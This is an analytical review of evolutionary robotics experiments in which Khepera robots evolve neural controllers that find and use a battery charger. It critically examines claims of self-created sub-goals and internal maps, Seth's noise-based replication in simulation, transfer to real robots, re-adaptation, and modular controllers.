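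In the survey *Reducing Human Design and Increasing Adaptability in Evolutionary Robotics*, Floreano says that once the robot had found the charger, it kept returning until the experimenters stopped it. During evolution, no controller had run for more than 57 seconds, so there was no direct selection for lasting longer. The simplest explanation is that each refill put the robot back in nearly its starting situation, so a controller that could manage two cycles could manage many more.

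Floreano and Mondada repeated the evolutionary run with different initial weights and reached comparable performance in 150 generations instead of 240. The result therefore probably did not depend on one lucky starting population, although both runs used the same laboratory's equipment and design. They succeeded only partially when they added obstacles to the arena.

### Did the robot create its own sub-goals?

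Floreano and Mondada describe finding the charger, returning to it in time and driving straight as "sub-goals created by the agent itself". The score includes none of the three, but they built much of what it leaves out into other parts of the experiment.

| Part of the job | What the experimenters supplied | What evolution found |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the charge | An input with the exact battery level | Weights that change the robot's course when the level is low |
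| Finding the charger | The room's only lamps, directly above it, and two light sensors | How to steer by the light |
| Recognizing the charger | A floor sensor that changes its signal only over black | How to use the signal, if at all |
| Refilling | An instant refill anywhere on the black floor | How to drive onto it |
| Leaving again | No points on the charging area | A quick turn and exit |
| A reason to go | Death at zero charge, and points for every further step of life | Nothing more was needed |

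The last row is the most important, and its incentive depends on Floreano and Mondada having divided each robot's total by 150, however long it had lived. In the survey, Floreano says that his experiments generally divided by the number of actions. If he and Mondada had done that here, a robot that spun in the open and died after 50 steps could have scored 50/50, or 1.0, while the careful recharger in the table above would have scored 0.93. Evolution would then have favored robots that ignored the charger.

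Floreano and Mondada acknowledge that variable life length gave an advantage to robots that found and used the charger. In his survey, Floreano goes further, saying that in experiments of this kind the environment puts pressure on the robots, while a simple score steers evolution in the desired direction. He adds that human design remains fundamental, since the user must choose the controller, its encoding and the fitness function. Floreano and Keller later wrote that the set-up was meant "to mimic a situation selecting for homing ability", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the robot came up with homing by itself.

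The score V · (1 − i) produced circles in the corridor, where the robot had no battery, and round trips to a charger in the arena, where it had one. The same score can evidently lead to very different behavior, which supports Floreano and Mondada's view that surroundings matter as much as the score. But the comparison is rough and can't show how much the battery contributed, because the corridor also had a different shape and its network had no hidden units and no light or floor sensors. Running the same arena and network with a score divided by steps lived would have been a more informative control.

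A controller with fixed weights has no access to its score, so no individual robot can have discovered that charging raises it. It is fair to call charging a sub-goal of the evolutionary process, but not a goal that a robot adopted.

In their later review, Floreano and Mondada connect the result to value systems, by which an agent judges what is good and what is not. They argue that in reinforcement learning the experimenter usually imposes the values, for instance by attaching a reward to a place, whereas evolution could let agents select their own. In the Khepera experiment, however, the rules already fixed the value of a visit to the charger, which was up to 0.30 on the score for a robot with five steps left and nothing for a robot with a full battery. The experimenters had in effect set up the "one point per step of work" reward without explicitly defining it as a reward.

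The experimenters gave the robot no rules for when to turn back to the charger, what route to take, how long to stay or what to do with a full battery, but the evolved controller handled all of these adequately. This saves a designer work, since even a simple corridor score had taken several attempts to get right. However, some of that effort went into designing the arena instead.

Driving straight is the weakest of the three proposed sub-goals. The score doesn't require it, because V counts wheel speed in either direction and a robot that spins on the spot scores as much as one that drives. The proximity sensors detect objects only within 4 to 5 cm, so a robot could have spun almost anywhere in the open until its battery was low and then driven to the charger, which takes about seven steps from the middle of the arena. This would have scored at least as well as crossing the arena from wall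 to wall, because every turn there brings the sensors close to a wall.

Perhaps straight driving survived because robots that traveled were more likely to come across the charger in early generations, and there was little selection pressure to change it later. It would then be more a leftover of how the behavior evolved than a means to a higher score. Floreano and Mondada stress that natural evolution is not an optimization procedure, and this explanation fits that view better than their description of straight driving as a sub-goal does.

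Floreano and Mondada propose dropping the fitness function and reproducing the robots that live longest, but in this arena that would probably eliminate the round trips too. A robot that stays on the black floor recharges at every step, so it never runs out of charge. Floreano and Mondada introduced the limit of 150 steps partly to end the lives of such robots. Selection for long life alone would still favor finding the charger, but it would give a robot no reason to leave. To make robots leave without using a score, the experimenters would have to place something else the robots need to survive away from the charger.

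## What the evolved controllers relied on when the arena changed

During evolution, the lamp in Khepera's arena always stood in the same corner, directly above the black floor. Floreano and Mondada changed features of the arena and reran the best controller, with its 102 parameters unchanged, to find out which features it depended on.

### Lamp off, lamp moved, charger disabled

With the lamp off, the robot at first drove much as usual. It crossed the arena in long lines that curved more than in the light, and turned at the walls. For the last 18 steps before its battery ran out, it drove in circles in the middle of the arena. Floreano and Mondada thought it was probably looking for a light source.

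Eighteen steps are 36 percent of a full charge, which fits their estimate that the robot starts for the charger at about a third of full charge. The circling began in darkness, so light cannot have triggered it, and the falling battery reading is the obvious trigger. The robot normally uses the lamp to tell which direction the charger is in. Without the lamp, it changed its behavior at the right time but did not find the charger.

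Floreano also moved the lamp to another corner and left the black floor where it was. The robot drove to the lit corner and stayed near it until its battery was empty.

The robot could hardly have recovered from this mistake. It normally reached the charger with between one and five steps of charge left, and the black floor was now more than 30 cm away, at least ten steps at top speed. To survive a misplaced lamp, a controller would have to set off much earlier, and it would then score lower on every ordinary trip. Evolution in an arena where the lamp never moved therefore selected against leaving that early.

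In the remaining test, Floreano stopped the battery from refilling. The robot started in the center with little charge left, drove to the black floor, and moved around on it until the charge ran out. Normally it turns on the spot and leaves almost at once. The lamp and the floor had not changed, so the missing refill must have kept it there. The battery reading therefore seems to control when the robot leaves the charger as well as when it returns.

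The robot drove in wider loops around the wrongly lit corner than on the dead charger. Floreano suggests it was probably looking for the black surface. A simpler description is that, when the battery is low, the robot turns more tightly over black floor than over grey. The comparison is slightly flawed because the arena is not square and the robot approached the two corners from different directions.

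### Did one unit hold a map of the arena?

From their recordings of the five hidden units, Floreano and Mondada drew the bolder conclusion that the controller had developed an internal map of the arena, which let the robot choose its path based on its location and remaining energy. The clearest evidence came from one unit, v_h4.

While the robot drove around, this unit kept a constant low activity, except for two steps after each turn. When the battery reached a critical level, the unit's activity rose until the robot arrived at the charger. Two other units were highly active nearly all the time except near walls, so they probably handled straight driving and turning.

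To look for a map, Floreano and Mondada placed the robot at regularly spaced positions and recorded each hidden unit's activation once at each position. They repeated this with a full and a low battery, and with the robot facing the lamp and facing the opposite corner. They held the feedback signals among the hidden units at their average values.

Contour lines of v_h4's activity over the arena formed an orderly pattern, with similar values at neighboring positions. When the robot faced away from the lamp, the lines were regularly oriented toward the charging area. When it faced the lamp, the pattern was quite different, but the charging area was still recognizable, with a gate-like shape in front of it where the robot usually entered. Most of the other units also showed some spatial order, though it was less precise.

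Floreano and Mondada compared this with findings in rats. Place cells in the rat's hippocampus fire only when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings, and head-direction cells in nearby regions fire depending on which way its head points. The researchers called the similarity "only functional", because a rat's location affects which cells fire, while the robot's affected how active one unit was. Even so, they concluded that reactions to stimuli could not fully explain the robot's behavior.

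The contour maps only weakly support this conclusion. With the feedback signals fixed, a unit's activity depends only on the twelve sensor readings at that moment. Light readings vary from place to place, so any unit connected to a light sensor will produce some kind of map.

Suppose a unit has a weight of 6 on the front light sensor, a constant of −3, and no other connections. Its activity is 0.92 close to the lamp, where the sensor reads 0.9. It falls to 0.50 in the middle of the arena, where the sensor reads 0.5, and to 0.08 in the far corner, where it reads 0.1. Contour lines of the unit's activity form smooth bands around the lamp. If the robot turns its back to the lamp, the front sensor reads low everywhere and the bands largely disappear. The unit appears sensitive to place and heading, although it only detects light. Plotting the same contours for a random network from the first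 generation would have shown how much of the pattern evolution had added.

Floreano and Mondada also tried a measurement that left the feedback running. They disconnected the wheels and recorded the units for a few seconds at each position. All of the units then cycled in a way unrelated to position, heading or battery level. The map therefore appeared only when they froze signals that the controller normally uses, and there is no evidence that the moving robot had access to it.

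The maps also looked almost the same with a full and a low battery, although v_h4 clearly followed the battery while the robot was driving. Floreano and Mondada proposed that the unit had two roles and that each measurement hid one of them. A simpler explanation is that a low battery may change the unit's activity only slightly in one step, and the feedback may build this up over many steps. That would also explain the gradual rise on the way to the charger.

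When Floreano and Mondada cut the controller's feedback connections, the robot could not even navigate properly. It also needed a moving start from some places. Together, these results are good evidence that the controller used information from earlier steps, which a purely reactive controller cannot do, though a memory of recent steps is much less than a map.

The Khepera's proximity sensors register nothing in the middle of the arena, so in the test without the lamp, its sensor readings there were the same everywhere. A robot with a map that did not depend on the lamp could in principle have kept track of its own movements and headed for the correct corner, but the Khepera circled.

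In his paper on re-adaptation, Floreano still refers to an "internal world map", but his explanation for the results with the moved lamp and the disabled charger is that the robot had learned to associate certain values of light intensity and direction with the charger's location. This association, combined with the battery reading and a little memory, is enough to explain the results of all three tests.

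### Seth's replication in simulation

The Lausanne group had tested the best controller from a single run in detail. In *Noise and the Pursuit of Complexity* (1998), Anil Seth found that another controller with the same network and a similar score might work differently.

Seth, at the University of Sussex, evolved the same kind of network in a simulated version of the arena. But his score averaged the wheel speeds, counting direction, so spinning on the spot with the wheels turning in opposite directions should earn almost nothing. He also gave each controller twelve trials instead of one.

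The simulation was deliberately crude. It used one look-up table for how the proximity sensors respond to a wall, another for the light sensors' angles, and a third for how far the robot moves in each direction. When the robot hit a wall, the program moved it to a random spot nearby and made a large random change to its heading and speed.

Seth then evolved controllers under two levels of noise. In the high-noise version, random errors affected the sensor readings, the robot's position and its turning during each trial. The arena's size, the charging area's radius, the light sensors' field of view and the amount of sensor noise also changed from trial to trial. In the low-noise version, nothing varied between trials and the errors within a trial were very small.

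Both versions produced controllers that repeatedly found the charger, and the best of them were equally fit. Their paths in the normal arena were not obviously different. Seth tested six robots of each type in simulated arenas with either the lamp or the black floor removed.

The low-noise robots drove in nearly the same way in every arena. They had evolved to go straight and turn at walls, and in the training arena this happened to bring them past the charger often enough. If a robot always turns by the same angle and its wheels move it exactly as commanded, its path tends to settle into a regular circuit. Evolution then only has to find a circuit that crosses the charging corner at least once every 50 steps.

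The high-noise robots reacted to both changes. Without the black floor, they drove to the corner where it had been and moved around there, as if searching. Without the lamp, they started off in fairly straight lines and soon began to circle. All six behaved this way, as did real Kheperas running high-noise controllers when Seth changed their arena. These results closely match the Lausanne tests, so the physical Khepera there seems to have evolved a high-noise controller, probably because its real wheels and sensors supplied enough noise.

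If an experimenter recorded only survival in the test without a lamp, the low-noise robots, which had simpler controllers, might seem more robust. They don't use the lamp, so they presumably kept crossing the charger, while the high-noise robots circled as their batteries ran down.

Removing the walls had the opposite effect. Seth extended the charging area into a full circle around the lamp and compared one robot of each type. The low-noise robot reached the charger only once in all its attempts, because it couldn't turn without a wall to react to. The high-noise robot also did worse than usual, but it succeeded much more often and sometimes came back more than once. Exact success rates from one robot of each type would mean little, but the difference fits what Seth found inside the networks.

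### What the hidden units responded to

The low-noise controllers' hidden units responded almost entirely to the proximity sensors. In the high-noise controllers, hidden units and wheel speeds also changed when nothing was near the robot. In the test without walls, the low-noise robot's hidden units were barely active.

Seth fed short bursts of input into the networks to check this without the influence of the robot's movements. Two of the six input patterns activated proximity sensors, two activated light sensors, one imitated the black floor, and one imitated an empty battery. A significantly larger share of hidden units responded strongly to light and to the empty battery in the high-noise controllers than in the low-noise ones. The low-noise controllers seemed to rely more on the proximity sensors, but this difference was not statistically significant.

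Seth says that his conclusions about the network differ from those of the Lausanne group, though his tests produced similar behavior. He describes units that respond to several senses, which the network combines to produce movement, and suggests that the high-noise robots act on some internal state influenced by the battery. In a later paper, *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis* (2002), he reports that controllers with noisy sensors combined several senses, while those with reliable sensors used only one.

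A hidden unit's response to an empty battery does not prove that the robot goes to the charger because its battery is low. Seth's evidence for this is less direct than the Lausanne test that set the battery level by hand. That test would have been easy to repeat in simulation with all twelve of his robots. Still, the high-noise robots' switch from straight lines to circles without the lamp looks very much like the one the Lausanne robot made at about a third of full charge.

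### Why a long life is not evidence of state-dependent return

A long life or a high score is weak evidence of how a robot uses its battery reading. Seth's low-noise controllers lived as long as the high-noise ones in the arena where they evolved, but their paths depended almost entirely on the walls.

A fixed circuit already gains most of the benefit of recharging, so selection may not go further. An observer who watched only the normal arena could easily mistake the fixed circuit for timely homing. In his doctoral thesis, *On the relations between behaviour, mechanism, and environment*, Seth (2000) likewise found that surprisingly simple mechanisms in other models produced behavior that researchers had thought might need complex ones.

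The training noise mattered because it made the fixed circuit unreliable. A 10-degree error in one turn puts the robot about 6 cm off course after it travels 35 cm, and the charging area has a radius of only about 8 cm. Errors from several turns add up, and a robot that follows a fixed pattern can't correct them. Steering toward the lamp tolerates them much better because the robot corrects its course at every step.

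A changing arena has a similar effect, because a circuit that crosses the charger in a small arena may miss it in a slightly larger one. Seth points out that a more specific score might produce the more responsive controllers without noise. But the designer would then have to say in the score what the robot should pay attention to.

High noise also made evolution faster, which is harder to explain. Seth speculates about the cause using a fitness landscape, an imaginary surface where each point is a possible controller and its height is that controller's score. A population that moves uphill in small steps can get stuck on a low peak. Noise might smooth the surface or remove some of its peaks, including the one that represents fixed circuits, so that the population climbs directly toward controllers that use light and battery level.

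A precise circuit may also be hard for mutation to preserve. A small change in one weight can move the whole path off the charger, whereas a controller that steers by light may still get there by a slightly different route. Seth's results are compatible with either explanation. Ragusa, Schossau and Hintze (2019), in *Controller Noise and the Evolution of Exploration and Exploitation*, later found that low to moderate noise in sensors, hidden states and outputs greatly improved agents evolved for an exploration and navigation task, so the benefit of noise is probably not peculiar to Seth's simulation.

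### From simulation to a real robot

Evolving robots in simulation saves a lot of time. Seth's runs were orders of magnitude faster than the ten days in Lausanne. But a controller that works in simulation may fail on a physical robot, a loss of performance that researchers call the reality gap.

Seth used a method that Jakobi (1997) developed in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*. Jakobi reasons that no simulation can include everything or model anything with perfect accuracy, so a designer should choose a small "base set" of interactions between robot and environment that is sufficient for the task. Seth's base set was the three interactions in his look-up tables: how the proximity sensors respond to walls, how the light sensors respond to the lamp, and how the wheels move the robot.

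Everything else that the program needs in order to run is an "implementation aspect", which may have no counterpart in the real world. Jakobi gives two conditions under which a controller should cross the reality gap:

- It depends only on the base set. He calls such a controller base set exclusive.
- It tolerates the differences between the modelled base set and the real one. He calls this base set robust.

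A designer forces evolution to meet the first condition by varying the implementation aspects so much between trials that no successful controller can rely on them, and the second by adding noise to the base set. Jakobi argues that if both work, it doesn't matter how inaccurate or incomplete the simulation is. The designer still has to choose a base set that is sufficient for the task and model it well enough to be useful, so the hypothesis is less extravagant than it sounds.

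Seth's simulation used a crude model of collisions, with random outcomes. This makes sense because the way a small robot bounces off a wall is hard to simulate accurately. A controller could not rely on a bounce that happened to send it toward the charger, so it did better by avoiding walls.

In the low-noise version, the arena never changed and the wheels hardly ever erred, and the controllers evolved to rely on both. They did not work well when Seth put them on real Kheperas. The high-noise controllers transferred consistently to a real arena with wooden walls and a torch at one corner, without further adjustment of the network. The real robots followed paths much like the simulated ones. They very occasionally hit a wall, but usually recovered and reached the charger when they needed to.

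Seth does not give a success rate for the real robots. Jakobi counts a transfer as successful if the robot reliably performs its task in reality, even if it behaves somewhat differently there, and admits that this judgment is often partly subjective. By that standard, the difference between Seth's two kinds of controller is clear, but it is hard to say how well the better kind performed.

These experiments did not close the gap between simulation and reality for the battery. Seth's Khepera drew its power from an external supply, so the charge that its controller sensed must still have been a number in software. A real battery charges slowly, and readings of its charge may be uncertain. Jakobi's approach suggests including these properties in the base set and varying them during evolution, for example by making the drain per step unpredictable. A controller that returned with as little charge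 left as the Lausanne robot did would then often run out, so evolution should favor controllers that return earlier.

Real sensor noise may also be correlated between sensors, unlike simple random errors. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* examined light, video and sonar sensors and found that readings from sensors on the same robot tend to fluctuate together. A simulation that included this synchrony produced better transfer than one with the standard noise model. This could matter for a recharging robot that uses two light sensors to steer to the charger. If a flicker in the lamp raises both readings together, the difference between them stays much the same and the robot can keep its course, whereas independent errors would make it swerve.

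### How the controllers do on the five tests

The table compares the Lausanne controller with Seth's two groups.

| Test | Lausanne controller | Seth's high-noise controllers | Seth's low-noise controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the charger | Yes, from most starting points | Yes, in simulation and on real robots | Yes in simulation, but not reliably on real robots |
| Returning because charge is low | Yes, in the test with the battery set by hand | Probably, from the behavior and the hidden units | Apparently not |
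| Allowing for distance | Unclear | No direct test | Unlikely, since the route ignores the charge |
| Coping with a changed arena | Runs flat when the lamp moves or goes out | Circles without the lamp, but sometimes reaches the charger without walls | Keeps its route without the lamp, but is almost helpless without walls |
| Seeking charge when it no longer serves the score | No test | No test | No test |

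The evidence for state-dependent return is strongest for the Lausanne controller, and the evidence for coping with change is strongest for Seth's high-noise controllers. The two groups ran different tests, so the evidence does not show that one evolved better than the other. With equal testing, the results might well have been similar.

The changes to the arena were all fairly harsh, and none moved the lamp and the charger together. Moving both would be a fairer test, and the Lausanne controller would probably pass it in its own arena, since the light and the floor would keep the same relation and the corners are much alike. A larger arena would be more informative. In Lausanne, a robot that starts for the charger at a third of full charge can just reach it from the farthest corner. In an arena twice as long and wide, it would run out of charge on many trips unless it used the brightness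 of the lamp to judge the distance and left earlier.

Seth's high-noise controllers evolved in arenas of different sizes, so they would be expected to cope with another size within that range. The test without walls went beyond the conditions they evolved in, and their partial success there suggests that steering by light and battery level carries over to new surroundings better than following a fixed route.

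None of these experiments provides evidence about the last test, because neither evolution nor learning continued under a new score. The Khepera stayed on the dead charger for a long time only because its battery reading never rose to the level at which it normally drives off, so the long stay is not evidence of persistence.

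## Retraining after a change, and adding a second task

When Floreano moved the lamp away from the charger, the best evolved controller drove the robot to the lit corner, and the battery ran out. The other 99 controllers in its generation differed from it and from each other. If evolution continued with the lamp in its new place, some of their descendants might manage to recharge.

In a later review, Floreano and Mondada distinguish between generalization by an individual and by a population. An individual controller generalizes if its network responds to features that stay the same when the arena changes. A population generalizes because its members differ, so a few of them may happen to suit the new conditions. Only the first kind immediately helps a robot already at work, because a population needs many more trials to recover, and the robot fails at its job if its battery runs flat during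 one of them.

### Moving the lamp and continuing evolution

Floreano continued evolving the whole population of generation 240 for 80 more generations in each of three changed arenas, keeping the same score, population size and mutation rate. The black floor stayed where it was, and the lamp stood in a different one of the other three corners each time.

Scores fell at first, but not sharply. With the lamp in either of the corners next to the charger, it took about 20 generations to evolve a controller that scored as well as the best one from generation 240. With the lamp in the corner opposite the charger, the best controllers recovered even faster, but the population's average score took as long to recover as in the other two arenas.

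Twenty generations is about a twelfth of the original run, but it still took 2,000 trials and roughly 20 hours on one robot. Floreano and Mondada estimated that the original run would have taken about six years on real batteries. At that rate, the recovery would have taken about six months.

The initial drop was small partly because even a robot that never finds the charger can score up to 0.33. Floreano's explanation is that some controllers in the population had been mediocre in the old arena but did better in the new one. Both effects probably contributed.

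Floreano attributes the fast recovery in the opposite corner to an internal map that he believes the controllers had developed. Rotating the map by 180 degrees would require changing only a few weights, compared with several for a 90-degree rotation. He suggests that the average recovered no faster because only the best controllers had a map worth reversing.

The result doesn't require a map. The lamp's corner is the brightest place in the arena and the opposite corner is the dimmest, so a controller that steers toward brighter light could reach a charger in the opposite corner by steering toward dimmer light instead. Because the Khepera has one light sensor at the front and one at the back, exchanging their roles would produce much of this change. A corner next to the lamp's has an intermediate brightness that many other points in the arena share, so to find a charger there the robot has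 to combine brightness with another cue, such as the direction of the light or contact with a wall.

Floreano reports one run for each corner, and each best score is the highest of 100 single lives from different starting points, so the exact speed of recovery is uncertain. The experiment also did not include a population that started from random weights with the lamp in the new place. The two runs in the original arena took 240 and 150 generations, so the old population almost certainly gave evolution a head start. But much of it may have come from driving fast and avoiding walls, which are useful wherever the lamp stands.

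### Back to the original arena

Floreano then tested whether the population had lost its old behavior. He took the controllers that had evolved for 80 generations with the lamp in a neighboring corner, moved the lamp back above the charger, and continued evolution for 30 generations. The best and average scores hardly dropped. He concluded that re-adaptation had not erased what the population had acquired earlier, although it was now stored in the population rather than in any one controller.

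A population probably could not have stored the ability to recharge in the old arena. At the mutation rate Floreano used, a typical number in a string changed 16 times over the 80 generations, and no controller benefited from that ability during that time.

Perhaps the controllers had instead become less dependent on the lamp's exact position, for example by searching more widely for the black floor. That would be a more useful result, since a single controller could then cope with both arenas. Floreano does not report running the best controller of the last generation in both arenas with its weights unchanged, which would have distinguished the two explanations.

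The average score did not rise during the 30 generations. Floreano concludes from this that a standard genetic algorithm, which optimizes for a single task, cannot keep re-adapting indefinitely. Evolution can only select among existing differences between individuals. At generation 240 the average was still rising, which he takes as a sign that the population had not yet converged on one solution, but another 80 generations presumably used up some of the remaining variety.

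Floreano assumed this loss of variety and did not measure it. The average might also have stayed level because it had barely fallen, or because mutation damaged so many copies in each generation that the average could not go much higher. His general point doesn't depend on this curve, though. Floreano and Mondada describe a trade-off between keeping a population diverse and letting it settle on a stable solution. A population varied enough to adapt to any change would contain many controllers that do badly at the current task, and their failures would have to be tolerated.

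Continued evolution can also adapt controllers to a new robot. Floreano and Mondada evolved controllers on the Khepera in the corridor for 106 generations, then moved them to the Koala, a much larger robot with six wheels. After about 30 more generations, the controllers drove full laps again. This experiment did not involve a battery or a charger.

### Obstacles in the arena

Moving the lamp left the floor open, so a robot could still drive straight to the charger once it had determined the direction. Obstacles were much harder to deal with. Floreano and Mondada placed small round objects, made of the same material as the walls, in the recharging arena. When the objects were there from the first generation, the robots did not evolve to reach the charger regularly.

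They then tried a more gradual approach, adding the obstacles only after the population had evolved to find the charger. This experiment lasted almost 1,000 hours, about four times as long as the original run. The best robots adapted somewhat, but they could reach the charger from very few starting positions.

Starting with an easier task was sensible, because if almost every random controller fails in the same way, their scores are nearly equal and selection cannot reliably favor the better ones. But the habits that evolved in the open arena may have been a poor starting point for the harder one. The robot had always turned right when it met a wall, and a small object of the same material would produce similar readings in its proximity sensors. It had also reached the charger with almost no charge left, so one detour could leave it stranded. In the new arena, the robot therefore had to leave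 for the charger earlier and steer around objects on the way, and changing only one of these habits might not have raised its score much.

Floreano and Mondada write that the result raises a serious question about how well their method would scale to harsher environments. They suggest letting each robot learn during its life. The score of a controller with fixed weights reflects only one set of weights, but a controller whose weights change as it drives passes through many sets, so its score also reflects how good the neighboring solutions are. A genetic string that is only close to a good solution can then earn points and be copied.

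### Evolving how connections change

Floreano later developed this idea with Joseba Urzelai, though on other tasks. *Evolution of Adaptive Synapses* describes controllers whose genes specify how the connections change rather than their strengths. Every connection starts each life with a random strength between 0 and 0.1, and the robot updates it every 100 milliseconds while it drives.

In their most compact version, five bits describe each unit in the network. One bit determines whether its outgoing signals excite or inhibit other units. Two bits select one of four rules for changing all its incoming connections, and two more set the rate of change η to 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. The simplest of the rules is

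w ← w + η · (1 − w) · x · y

where w is the strength of the connection, x is the activity of the sending unit and y is the activity of the receiving unit. A connection grows stronger when both units are active, and the factor (1 − w) keeps it below 1. For example, with w at 0.1, η at 0.3 and both units at 0.9, the first update raises w to 0.32. After five updates, or half a second, it is 0.78.

The simplest rule can only strengthen a connection. A second rule can also weaken it when the receiving unit is active and the sending unit is not, and a third can weaken it when the sending unit is active and the receiving unit is not. The last rule strengthens connections between units with similar activity and weakens those between units whose activity differs by more than half the possible range.

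Urzelai and Floreano tested these controllers on a task without recharging. A Khepera with a small camera had to drive over a black patch at one end of an arena to switch on a lamp at the other end. It then earned points for the time it spent on a grey area beneath the lit lamp. The robot had no simulated battery, and every life lasted 50 seconds.

In ten simulated runs of each kind, the best controllers with evolved rules scored about 0.6 and the best with evolved fixed weights about 0.5. The rule-based populations took about 40 generations to reach the level that the fixed-weight populations took more than 100 to reach. The rule-based controllers also needed a much shorter string, 60 bits for 12 units instead of 720 bits for 144 connections.

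The changing connections were essential to the behavior. When Urzelai and Floreano stopped the changes and fixed all connections at small random values, at the maximum, or at their average values from a normal run, the robot never completed the task.

They then tested the best controllers, with no further evolution, under four kinds of change:

- **Wall color.** Grey and black walls reflect less infrared light, so the proximity sensors detect them later. The rule-based robots still completed the task. None of the fixed-weight robots did, and many got stuck against the walls.
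- **From simulation to a real Khepera.** The rule-based robots lost a little of their score, mostly because some of them circled around the goal without stopping on it. Fixed-weight robots lost significantly more.
- **From the Khepera to the Koala.** Rule-based controllers found the switch and then the lamp on the larger robot too, and again lost less.
- **Random positions for the switch and the lamp.** Rule-based robots lost about 25 percent of their score, and fixed-weight robots about 65 percent.

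The fixed-weight robots drove in loops that happened to cross both the switch and the goal. Like Seth's low-noise controllers, they relied on a fixed route, which fails when the layout changes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to fixed weights, since Seth's high-noise controllers also had them and coped much better. Fixed-weight controllers evolved with the switch and lamp in varying places might have lost far less than 65 percent. Urzelai and Floreano argue that adding noise or variety works only if the designer knows in advance what will change. Their controllers handled changes they had not met during evolution, which is an advantage for a robot going somewhere unfamiliar.

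A more serious problem for recharging is that the robots lost some of the behaviour they had acquired. Once a robot had reached the lamp, it was no longer attracted to the black stripe that marked the switch. If the light went off at that point, the robot turned in place instead of going back to switch the light on. Urzelai and Floreano call the process "adaptation" rather than "learning" because they have no evidence that the controller gains lasting new skills.

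A recharging robot that could make the journey only once would last for two charges. Urzelai and Floreano attribute this limit to evolution, which never required the robots to repeat the task, so evolving them through several recharges in one life might solve the problem. Without a test on a robot with a battery, the evidence for evolved rules in recharging remains indirect. In an earlier experiment, also without a battery, Floreano and Mondada evolved such rules for driving in the corridor and reached the level of fixed weights almost twice as fast.

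### Adding object collection

Robots usually recharge so that they can do some other job, and in the original experiment the Khepera's job was just to keep moving. In *Evolution and Learning in Autonomous Robotic Agents*, Floreano and Urzelai gave the robot a more useful job. It had to pick up small objects and drop them outside the arena, recharging when necessary.

The controller consists of modules, each of which handles one behavior. A module contains a small activation network, which uses the sensor readings to determine whether the module becomes active, and a part that produces the movement. Active modules compete through links by which one module can switch off another. The winner controls the robot for a short time, and then the competition starts again. The designers chose the modules, and evolution set the activation networks and the links.

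| Module | What it does | Origin of the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Wander | Drives around the arena | Learned in a few seconds, before evolution |
| Follow-Light | Drives toward the lamp over the charger | Programmed |
| Recharge | Stops all motors until the battery is full | Programmed |
| Obstacle-Avoidance | Turns or backs away from objects | Learned before evolution, by keeping proximity readings low |
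| Object-Identification | Tells objects it can grip from walls | Learned in about 20 minutes, from a light barrier in the gripper |
| Object-Grasp | Lowers the gripper, closes it and lifts | Programmed |
| Object-Release | Drives to a wall and drops the object over it | Programmed |

Floreano and Urzelai began with only the first four modules and no gripper. The simulated battery lasted 40 to 60 seconds, depending on how much the motors worked, and took 5 seconds to recharge. A life could last about two battery charges, and a robot that never recharged could score at most about 0.55, so robots could again score higher by recharging and living longer. After only 20 generations, some controllers explored the arena and recharged in time.

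The original run took 240 generations, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable. The Lausanne controller had to evolve steering by light, avoiding walls and driving off the charger. Here the robot already had these abilities and mainly had to evolve when to use each one. The arena apparently contained small objects at this stage too. If so, the modules solved something close to the obstacle task that the single network had failed at, probably because a separate module could already steer around objects.

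The robots' scores show that they recharged, but not that they returned because the battery was low. Floreano and Urzelai did not repeat the test in which the battery level was set by hand. Their controller had one module that drove straight to the lamp and another that waited until the battery was full, so the remaining question was when the controller switched to them.

For the second stage, they mounted the gripper, added the last three modules, and gave the robot 0.5 points for each object it picked up and another 0.5 for each one it dropped outside. They locked the genes for the existing modules so that mutation and the swapping of string ends could not damage them. After a few more generations, the best robots did the whole job, removing up to five objects and recharging once in a single life.

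Locking the genes preserved the recharging skill, which is much safer than relying on the population to retain it. Evolution could still influence when the robot recharged, because the new modules had links that could switch off the old ones. For example, a robot carrying an object could finish the delivery before driving to the lamp.

The modules also helped when the objects changed. Floreano and Urzelai replaced the 10 mm wide objects with 25 mm wide ones, which the robot often mistook for walls. Object-Identification then resumed learning and adapted to the new size by itself. The recorded relearning covers 200 actions of about three seconds each, or about ten minutes. The rest of the controller, including recharging, did not have to change. But this works only when the change falls within one module's job and that module can check its own mistakes. Follow-Light could not check its mistakes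 or adapt if someone moved the lamp away from the charger, because it is a fixed program that drives to the lamp.

In their review, Floreano and Mondada make a general objection to evolving with higher-level building blocks. This approach can produce complex controllers very quickly, but what the experimenter builds in limits what the controllers can organize for themselves. That limit matters a lot to a researcher studying whether recharging can emerge, but little to someone who just wants a robot to keep the arena tidy.

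### Choosing among ready-made behaviors

Nicolas Godzik, in Paris, mainly studied how to divide the work between the designer and evolution. In *Evolving Symbolic Controllers*, Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag (2003) had the designer supply a set of elementary behaviors and evolution assemble them. The network in such a controller outputs actions such as "move forward" or "turn left" instead of wheel speeds.

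In his doctoral thesis, *Approches évolutionnaires pour la robotique modulaire et anticipatoire*, Godzik (2005) extends this to what he calls supervisors. At every step, a supervisor picks one behavior, such as "explore" or "go to the light", from a library. The library can contain both programmed and previously evolved behaviors, so a supervisor's own behavior could be included in the next library. Godzik validates the approach on homing with battery recharge and compares it with ordinary evolved networks.

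A simple hypothetical supervisor illustrates how much the library contributes. It chooses "go to the light" whenever 3.5 − 10b is positive, where b is the battery level from 0 to 1, and "explore" otherwise, so it heads for the charger when the battery is below 35 percent. In the Lausanne arena, the trip from the farthest corner uses about 32 percent of a full charge, so this rule would in principle keep the robot alive from anywhere. Evolution would have to find two numbers, 3.5 and 10, instead of 102.

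The supervisor would also send the robot back to the charger when its charge is low, almost by construction, because it responds only to the battery level. It would not allow for the distance to the charger, though it could evolve to do so if it also received the light readings.

Godzik favors this compromise because both extremes become harder as tasks grow. A designer who programs everything must also work out how all the parts interact, while leaving everything to evolution requires a score that guides it, which can be just as laborious to write for a difficult task. He cites a light-seeking experiment by Tuci, Harvey and Quinn, who got better results with a general network without modules than earlier researchers had with a carefully designed one, but had to tune the rewards instead. The Khepera recharging experiment fits this argument, except that most of its tuning went into the arena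 and the length of life.

He also argues that a designer can understand a supervisor more easily, because its outputs are recognizable behaviors. That would have helped in Lausanne, where Floreano and Mondada needed many recordings to find out what a network with five hidden units was doing.

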